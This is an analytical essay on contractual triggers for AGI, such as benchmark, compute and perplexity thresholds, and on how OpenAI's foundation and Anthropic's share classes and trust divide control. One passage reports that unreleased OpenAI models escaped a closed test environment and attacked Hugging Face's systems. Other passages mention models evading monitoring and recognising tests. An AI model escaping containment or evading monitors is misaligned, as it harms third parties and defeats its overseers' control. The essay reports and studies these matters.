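Test scores become outdated as contractual thresholds for AGI, though they seem like an obvious choice. Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Under a 2020 contract that set the threshold at 85%, GPT-4 would have counted as AGI. A 95% threshold could never have been met honestly, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

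Legislators have often used computing power as a proxy for capability. California's SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Operations are easy to count, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer of them. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less computing power than that threshold, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

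For payments, a fixed date is usually best, because both sides can price it and nobody has a reason to misdescribe the technology. A date is a poor way to decide who controls a system, because whether control should change depends on what the system can do. A panel is better for that purpose if it has access to unreleased models and must examine them at set intervals. The parties can also combine the two, which limits the damage if the panel never acts. OpenAI and Microsoft did this when they agreed that Microsoft's research rights would end when a panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

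### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a trigger that would make developers stop, instead of moving rights from one holder to another. It rests on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the N tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

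loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures for loss, or log-perplexity, on 22 November. Lower values mean better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

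Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could monitor AI behaviour better, for instance with a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits change as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one.

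That gives the proposal a consequence and a partial definition. Altman and Brockman did not specify a number, a judge or a penalty. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki had also not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

An advantage of the measure is that a developer can read the loss during pretraining, the first stage of training, before turning the model into a product or an agent. A limit could therefore take effect before a dangerous system exists. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, who called it a natural metric to build limits around. The article also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who remarked that nobody had predicted which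 capabilities would appear at which score. Without such predictions, it is hard to know where to set a limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One problem with a limit based on pretraining loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped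 GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Other evidence supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's measure changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, at the same perplexity, openly published reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the best such models. If that holds for the leading developers, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

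Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he thinks a developer could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. The loss per token also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any limit. A developer could make its models look further from the limit by switching to longer tokens. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this problem, but a developer could still make the pretrained model look worse and recover the ability later.

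Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit would probably lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's abilities, how well it evades monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers, but developers could game them too, especially as models get better at recognising tests. According to IT之家, he also suggests resident outside auditors, which may be his most useful proposal. An auditor who can inspect the training runs could notice a developer making its scores look worse, whichever measure the developers agree on.

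### Three tests applied to the systems of late 2026

Suppose a contract transfers control of OpenAI's best models once they count as AGI, and a judge must decide in December 2026 whether they do.

Under the Charter's definition, the answer depends on whether "work" includes physical work. Pachocki reports transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and the model at 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had posed. But a language model can't nurse a patient or wire a house, so if physical work counts, the judge should probably say no. Fortune paraphrased the definition as covering most economically valuable "cognitive tasks", done as well as a human or better. Under that wording, the judge could defend a yes, given evidence that the models also manage ordinary office work with little supervision. The difference in wording matters because a yes would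 change who controls the system.

OpenAI fails the reported profit test if the judge looks at past earnings. Altman described OpenAI's revenue in April as "relatively small" beside its spending on computing. But the test concerned the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, which values OpenAI at about $500 billion. Investors who pay that price expect far more than $100 billion in profit over time. OpenAI could cite the valuation as proof that it can earn that much, and Microsoft would reply that the valuation reflects systems OpenAI has yet to build. Microsoft's reading is better because the test referred to systems that OpenAI "has developed", but a judge would still have to separate the value of today's models from that of their successors.

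For the third test, suppose the contract uses a loss of 0.70, the upper end of Pachocki's window. On the published figures, the model clearly would not count as AGI, and it still would not if OpenAI made the same pretrained model far more capable through reinforcement learning. The judge would also have to trust OpenAI's reported score, because the company measures it on text from its own internal codebase.

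## Giving control to a nonprofit: OpenAI and its foundation

Whatever trigger an arrangement uses, somebody has to be ready to take charge when AGI arrives. A charity is an obvious candidate because it has no owners who profit from its sales. A charity has controlled OpenAI since 2015, and no other leading developer has tested nonprofit control under comparable financial pressure.

### What a charity offers and what it lacks

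An ordinary company's board would have to explain to investors why it kept a profitable AGI off the market, but a charity's board must serve the charity's purpose, so it would have to explain why it released an AGI that harmed the public.

Delaware's attorney general enforces OpenAI's charitable purpose and represents the people the charity exists to serve. Those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Someone in Lagos or Jakarta has no vote in OpenAI, so an official with a legal duty to represent them is worth having.

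But a state of about a million people elects that official, and attorneys general have local concerns too. The preamble to California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI mentions jobs and tax revenue, and the first numbered term keeps the company's headquarters in the state. These concerns are legitimate, but they give an attorney general reasons to hesitate before challenging a large local employer.

A charity can't sell shares. OpenAI said in December 2024 that it had raised about $137 million in cash donations as a nonprofit. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). If AGI costs anything like that, a charity can only build it through a company that takes investors' money.

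The directors of a charity without voting members choose their own successors. Investors can't buy their way onto such a board, but nobody can vote out a board that has become lazy or too close to the chief executive. An attorney general can sue over a breach of duty, but poor judgment usually doesn't count as one.

### The 2019 design

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board managed the capped-profit company through a subsidiary that acted as the company's general partner. This gave the nonprofit more control than a power to appoint directors would have, because it could make decisions itself instead of having to find directors willing to make them. According to OpenAI's announcement, only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the company, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

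OpenAI's charity had very few resources for overseeing its for-profit company. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the charity's expenses, according to its tax filings, fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up the company. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted there, warns that tax forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI was pursuing its mission, since that also depends on the product. Still, the figures suggest that the directors had hardly any staff of their own and relied on the company's executives for most of what they knew.

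### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A majority of the board could legally do this without any investor's consent, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

The outcome depended on people the board didn't control. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many objected to a dismissal that nobody had properly explained. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares at a valuation that SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* puts at roughly $86 billion. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its existing models, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Some investors considered suing the board,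 according to a Reuters report that Not For Private Gain cites, although their agreements put the Charter ahead of their returns.

Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, is still on it.

The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale and published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account can be reconciled with the review, because a board that can't trust what it is told about safety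 has a safety problem even if it has no concerns about a particular product. OpenAI has not published the full review.

The episode is evidence against nonprofit control, but perhaps weaker evidence than people often assume. The directors gave staff almost no explanation, went through two interim chief executives in three days, and identified no specific danger to the public. A board that halted a dangerous system and published its reasons might keep more of its staff. It would still be in a poor bargaining position, because employees could leave and take their knowledge of the research methods with them, and somebody else would own the computers. None of the conditions regulators have set since addresses this weakness.

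### The 2025 settlement, power by power

In the December 2024 plan, a year after the crisis, the nonprofit's leaders themselves proposed to give up control. The board reversed course in May 2025. OpenAI told California it did so after deliberation, "consultation with civic leaders" and talks with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general. On either account, the board had been willing to surrender the power its purpose seemed to depend on, and outside officials had a large part in preserving that power.

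The attorneys general set their conditions that October in two similar documents, a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California and a statement from Delaware.

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the PBC's directors, but the California Attorney General's text describes only its power to appoint them as "sole." *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* says the foundation has sole authority over both, but shareholders can also remove directors.

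These powers depend on the Class N common stock, which only the foundation holds. The foundation's share of the company's value comes from separate, ordinary shares. Bracy and Orson Aguilar point out in a critical article, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), that the foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board. It could also keep the ordinary shares and give up Class N, a decision the memorandum leaves to the foundation's board.

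As long as it holds Class N, the foundation can veto six kinds of change. The company needs its written approval to

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend its mission
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for one existing class
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that specifically harms the Class N holder.

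The list protects the foundation's position well against everyone except the foundation's own directors.

The rule that the PBC's directors may consider only the mission applies only to safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the rule appears not to cover lobbying, and it is unclear whether it would cover a contract with the Pentagon. Much of the pressure to release a model early comes from commercial decisions that the rule doesn't cover, such as how much computing power to order and what revenue to promise investors.

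According to Gioino (2026), OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured, leaving only the aim that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The rule stops directors from considering profit, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A director who sincerely believes that people gain most from early access could therefore approve a risky release and still be following the rule.

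The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes but can't veto them. The foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. A notice that lacks material facts doesn't count, and the foundation pays the reasonable cost of any experts who assess the proposal. If the attorney general objects, the only step left is to go to court, and three weeks is a short time to prepare a case of this size. Regular meetings should help, since foundation directors must be available to California twice a year and senior company executives every quarter.

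### Removing a director, in numbers

The clearest gap in the foundation's control is that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote. The size of this gap depends on the foundation's stake.

Suppose the foundation holds a fraction f of the shares and votes against removal. The fraction of all the other shares needed to remove a director is then

(2/3) / (1 − f).

When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26% of the shares, so the other shareholders needed about 90% of their shares (0.667 / 0.74) to remove a director it supported. This assumes that each share has one vote, that the threshold is two thirds of all shares, and that the foundation's ordinary shares count in the vote. Not For Private Gain treats them as counting, since it argues that the 26% makes removal harder. If they didn't count, two thirds of the other shares would be enough.

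New share issues reduce f. Not For Private Gain estimated that the stake fell to 22.3% if all $122 billion raised in March 2026 bought new shares. SmartAsset reported that OpenAI secured about $11 billion more in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in a round that could reach $20 billion. The table extends the calculation to that round and to two hypothetical cases. Its last column gives the percentage of the company whose owners would have to side with the foundation, or abstain, to defeat a removal.

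| Situation | Foundation's stake | Other shares needed to remove a director | Allies the foundation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26% | 90% | 7% of the company |
| After the March 2026 round | 22.3% | 86% | 11% |
| If the November 2026 round reaches $20 billion | 21.9% | 85% | 11% |
| If a public offering then adds new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company | 19.7% | 83% | 14% |
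| If the foundation sells all its ordinary shares | 0% | 67% | 33% |

Shares issued to staff would lower the foundation's stake a little further, but dilution on this scale doesn't change much. Microsoft's stake matters more. According to OpenAI, Microsoft held roughly 27% at closing and everyone else apart from the foundation held 47%, so those other shareholders couldn't have reached the two thirds needed for a removal without Microsoft. That is still true after the later rounds unless Microsoft has sold a large part of its stake. If the foundation sold all its shares, Microsoft could no longer block a removal on its own.

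Shareholders other than the foundation can remove only a third of the board in any twelve months. The PBC has nine voting directors, so these shareholders could remove three in a year and the whole board in a little over two years. But the foundation would choose every replacement, and could choose people who share the removed directors' views. The threat of removal might still influence a director who wants to avoid a public dismissal.

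### The power to halt a release

The foundation can still make some decisions itself through its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees "model development and deployment" across the group and can require precautions, including halting a release.

California's memorandum describes the committee's authority in two ways that could differ greatly in practice. Under one clause, a contract will give the committee an "effective approval right", which suggests that OpenAI can't release a model until the committee approves it. Another clause lets the committee halt a release, which suggests that OpenAI can release a model unless the committee objects. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) says the committee has final authority over releases. But the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, leaves that decision to Altman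 or his designee. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it didn't mention the powers in the settlement. The contract would resolve the question, but it hasn't been published. The attorney general is entitled to a copy.

The best evidence of how the committee works comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had held up other models by requesting more data before "final review", and that nobody had pushed back. In September, Not For Private Gain reported no later use of the power.

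The phrase "final review" suggests that the committee does examine models before release, which is encouraging. But the public doesn't know which models Kolter meant or how long they were delayed. His account shows that the committee can delay a release when the company is willing to wait, which is a much weaker step than halting one. As far as outsiders can tell, the committee has never had to stop a model that Altman was determined to release.

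On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it had not released had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and outside investigations. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack.

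The committee's power to halt releases was no use here, although its wider oversight of development should have covered the tests. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

The committee may lack the people to do this work. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". That description is strange because the foundation's strongest remaining power concerns safety. The foundation could fix some of this quickly by using its right to free help from the company's staff, which would be better than having no inspectors,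 though engineers paid by the company aren't ideal for the job.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said the foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". All but one of them joined the company's board at the restructuring. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for directors in this position not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

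OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on the company's board see its papers. That makes it harder to withhold information from them, which was one of Toner's complaints about 2023. But a few shared directors could achieve the same thing.

Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten foundation directors in office before September 2026 as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July run Nubank and BNY, both large corporate customers of OpenAI. The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, which the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

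At its most suspicious, Not For Private Gain reads the overlap as turning Class N into a takeover defence. If the foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their sole power to appoint the board would chiefly protect them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit while Musk was trying to buy it. OpenAI may have wanted both to prevent a takeover and to keep the nonprofit in control, and the documents would be the same whichever motive it had.

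Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 is the best evidence against that reading, because the board chooses its own members and it chose a critic. According to Jordan News, Christiano has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He also sits on the Safety and Security Committee, but is only a non-voting observer at the company.

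Christiano is also the second director who sits only on the foundation's board, which the attorneys general required within a year of the restructuring. His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition that at least two directors stay off the company's board. California's wording is stricter. It requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in office when the parties signed, a newcomer doesn't count, and one of the original directors should have left the company's board by late October 2026. OpenAI's structure page describes a director who will "transition", which fits that reading. But the clause was meant to add a second independent voice, and Christiano is probably more independent than anyone who would have moved across, so a court would be unlikely to order more.

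The change in the rule for dismissing the chief executive has had less attention. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss him. Dismissal now requires two thirds of the company's directors who are not employees, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Eight of the nine voting directors are not employees, so six must agree and three can block a dismissal. The 2023 dismissal would have met the two-thirds requirement, because all three directors who were not employees voted for it.

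The foundation could get around the higher threshold by replacing the company directors who were blocking a dismissal. It has eleven directors, so six votes would be enough if its board decides by simple majority, as boards normally do. Kolter and Christiano could supply two of the six, so only four of the directors who sit on both boards would have to join them, instead of six. The foundation's control could matter in a crisis for this reason, but using it would be slow and very public.

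### The foundation's wealth and the planned share listing

The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, calls the foundation the largest US charity.

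This wealth gives the foundation a reason to hesitate before it halts anything. About $140 billion of it was ordinary equity. If a halted release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose some $14 billion, or fourteen years of grants at the rate it has pledged for 2026. The directors may not weigh that loss in a safety decision, but they would know about it. Selling the shares and investing elsewhere would end this conflict, but it would also make the directors easier to remove, as the table shows, and ordinary investors would dislike a controlling body with no financial stake in the company.

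A public listing, which OpenAI has put off until at least 2027, would make these issues more pressing. When the company filed its draft papers, it said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". OpenAI would have to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so investors and the public would see the foundation's rights in more detail.

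The settlement does not prevent OpenAI from listing its shares, and the Class N powers would survive a listing unless the foundation agreed to change them. OpenAI would presumably be a controlled company, like SpaceX and Anthropic, because the foundation alone elects the directors. The stock exchange would then not require a majority of independent directors, but the memorandum still would. Shareholders who sued over losses from a halted release would have a weak case, because the company's certificate forbids directors to consider shareholders' finances in safety decisions. That clause may be one of the settlement's most useful terms, because it gives directors who fear a lawsuit a legal defence.

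### Companies that foundations own

OpenAI's arrangement is unusual in the United States, partly because a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed as a public charity, and the limit doesn't apply to public charities. The best evidence on whether such control lasts comes from Denmark, where foundations control large companies such as Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77% of its votes. Like OpenAI's foundation, it controls a company in which other investors hold most of the capital.

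Foundation control tends to last. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies and found that those owned by foundations changed hands less, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. A sceptic could reply that foundations often receive companies that are already successful. OpenAI's foundation also has a different purpose. Danish foundations are commonly chartered to look after the company, so their mission and the business rarely conflict, whereas OpenAI's mission might one day require its foundation to keep the company's best product off the market.

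Separation between the two boards seems to help. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) studied 121 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. They found that companies performed better economically when they had more "managerial distance", meaning that the foundation's structure did more to separate its board from the running of the company. The association doesn't prove that distance caused the better performance, but it counts against OpenAI's argument for near-identical boards, because distance apparently didn't hurt even the business.

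In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The attorney general, who was running for governor, argued that a sale would harm the local community and obtained an injunction, and the trustees gave up. But the trust exists to educate poor children, and Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that the intervention cost it roughly $850 million. The attorney general had protected local voters at the expense of the children the trust serves. OpenAI's beneficiaries run a similar risk because most of them live outside California and Delaware.

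Novo Nordisk provides the closest comparison with November 2023. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground to Eli Lilly, its foundation demanded a much larger change to the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other independent directors stepped down, and the foundation's own chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over the following month. Staff didn't revolt and the decision stood. The foundation had most of the votes, and it wanted better sales, as other shareholders did. OpenAI's directors also had the legal power in 2023, but they used it against the financial interests of staff and investors, as a foundation would if it withheld an AGI.

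## Dividing votes among trustees, founders and investors

Foundations hold the controlling shares of Novo Nordisk and OpenAI, but other kinds of shareholders can hold them too. Anthropic has separated voting rights from financial stakes more elaborately than any other leading AI developer. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the most prominent early adopters of structures that depart from the usual Silicon Valley model. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its trustees, founders and investors have each held a different part of the control over the company.

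### Five classes of share

The cover of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of a general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
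| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of a general vote, from a single share | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

In a general vote, shareholders as a whole decide matters such as a merger or a shareholder's proposal, and they elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

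The founders' 50.1% is a fixed proportion. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which summarises the final prospectus, explains that the weight of the Class F share adjusts when Anthropic issues more Class A shares. If Class A carries A votes in total, the founders' share carries

(0.501 / 0.499) × A, or about 1.004 × A.

New shares therefore can't dilute the founders' control, whereas every share issue slightly weakens the OpenAI Foundation's. Class N shares generally convert into Class A and gain votes when a business partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Those votes also come out of the 49.9%, so they reduce the voting power of other Class A holders but not that of the founders' special share.

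### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company created the trust in 2023. Shareholders usually elect the directors of a public benefit corporation, so directors who put the public first would depend on investors for their seats. Anthropic wanted some directors to answer to people with no money at stake, especially when its decisions would affect people far outside the company. When its Series C funding round closed, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds.

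Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote on a Harvard Law School forum in October 2023 that the trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Its trustees also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. The board now has seven seats, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), so a majority is four.

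Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who served one-year terms. Since then, the existing trustees have selected new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists four trustees in October 2026, so one seat was empty. The four were Stubbs; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

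The trustees don't run the company or set its strategy. They advise its leaders and choose directors, and the directors make the decisions.

### The founders' share

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each continuing founder has one vote on how the LLC casts its 50.1% of the votes, regardless of how many ordinary shares they own. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member and has no say in this vote.

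A majority of the members normally decides, though some decisions need a larger majority. If the members can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A votes, provided there is a quorum, so a deadlock among the founders would give the decision to ordinary shareholders. Seven members can deadlock on a yes-or-no vote only if somebody abstains or is absent, whereas six could also deadlock by splitting evenly.

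The founders own a fairly small part of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% in August. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders held between 241 and 245 million Class A shares at the end of September, including certain stock options, for a total of 1.70 billion. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. Founders can vote these shares as they like, even against Founder LLC's position.

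According to Business Standard, the arrangement follows the one at Palantir, the data analysis company. Palantir's founders also hold a special class of share, but it normally brings their combined votes to just under half, so all the other shareholders together could in principle outvote them. Anthropic's other shareholders can't outvote Founder LLC even if they all agree.

Anthropic's founders argue that their knowledge and commitment justify this control. Wang and colleagues add that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their motive to pursue profit for themselves. The pledge doesn't remove that motive, since each founder would still have about $4 billion at the offer price. A founder who wants to give away a fortune also has a reason to make it larger.

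Dividing the votes among seven people is better than giving them to one, as SpaceX does, because a chief executive who wanted to override a safety objection would need three colleagues to agree. But these seven left OpenAI together and have run a company together for five years, so they may be slower to disagree than strangers would be.

### How few people can decide

Four Anthropic founders can decide a general vote because they form a majority of Founder LLC, whose one share outweighs all other votes combined. They can therefore also choose the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect. In a passage quoted by Protos, Anthropic warns that buyers of Class A shares can't swing a general vote "regardless of how they vote".

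The number of trustees needed to choose a majority of the board depends on the trust's voting rule. Delaware law generally lets a majority act when there are three or more trustees, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. If the trust follows that rule, three trustees can choose four of the seven directors, whether the trust has four members or its full five. If it required unanimity, all four or five trustees would have to agree, and a single trustee could keep the present directors in office.

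Three trustees with no financial stake can thus choose the people who run the company, while four founders with large stakes can settle almost everything that goes to shareholders. Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to withhold an AGI that its founders want to release. The founders can't vote on the four Class T directors, so three trustees could replace any of those directors who favoured release. The new majority could then order Dario Amodei to stop the release, or dismiss him.

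In 2024 TIME reported that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, had told anxious investors and clients that OpenAI's November 2023 crisis could not happen at Anthropic. A spokesperson gave a narrower assurance in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, which covered only dismissals by the trust itself, not by the directors it elects. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic as it designed the trust, thought a repeat was possible. She was right, at least as far as the formal powers go. But the trustees have to act through directors, which slows them down and would give both sides time to explain themselves, something OpenAI's staff and investors never got.

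### Who can overrule the trust

If the founders were outvoted on the board, they could still turn to the employees, who hold Class E shares. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Business Standard described the employees' votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

The employees' position therefore matters most in a dispute, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than OpenAI's did, since many joined for that reason, but they also hold stock that would lose value if the company shelved its best product. The trust's power seems secure as long as either the founders or the staff support it. It is weakest when both want to release a system and only the trustees object, which is the situation Anthropic created the trust to handle.

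Anthropic has always allowed for changes to its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. In 2023 it explained that most amendments would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. Because the trust was an experiment, large enough supermajorities of stockholders could also change it on their own, and the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic gave no figures at the time, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

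A later analysis by the same project, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found stronger protection in the charter then in force. Class T would last until the trust itself chose to convert it, and while it existed the company could not take away its holder's powers. This protects the share better than the trustees, because somebody who could amend the trust's own terms could change who controls the share without changing its powers. The charter also required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total votes. That is very short for part-time trustees, compared with the 21 days that California's attorney general gets at OpenAI.

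The founders' listing-day votes make the size of any supermajority more important. Suppose a change needed a fraction t of all general votes, with no separate vote by class. The founders' special share supplies 0.501, so the fraction of Class A votes they would need is

(t − 0.501) / 0.499.

If the founders held half the votes, they would need the support of a third of Class A to meet a two-thirds threshold, half of it to meet a 75% threshold, and 70% of it to meet an 85% threshold. These figures are illustrative, and Anthropic's actual terms are in the prospectus's description of capital stock. A threshold that looked demanding when investors held ordinary shares can become much easier to reach once the founders hold half the votes, so anyone who adds a founders' class to an existing arrangement should recalculate every threshold in it.

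### When the founders leave

Founder control is supposed to end when too few founders remain. According to Libnanews, once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, another 450 days must pass before Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Business Standard reported before the filing that a founder would also have to keep a minimum number of shares to count as eligible.

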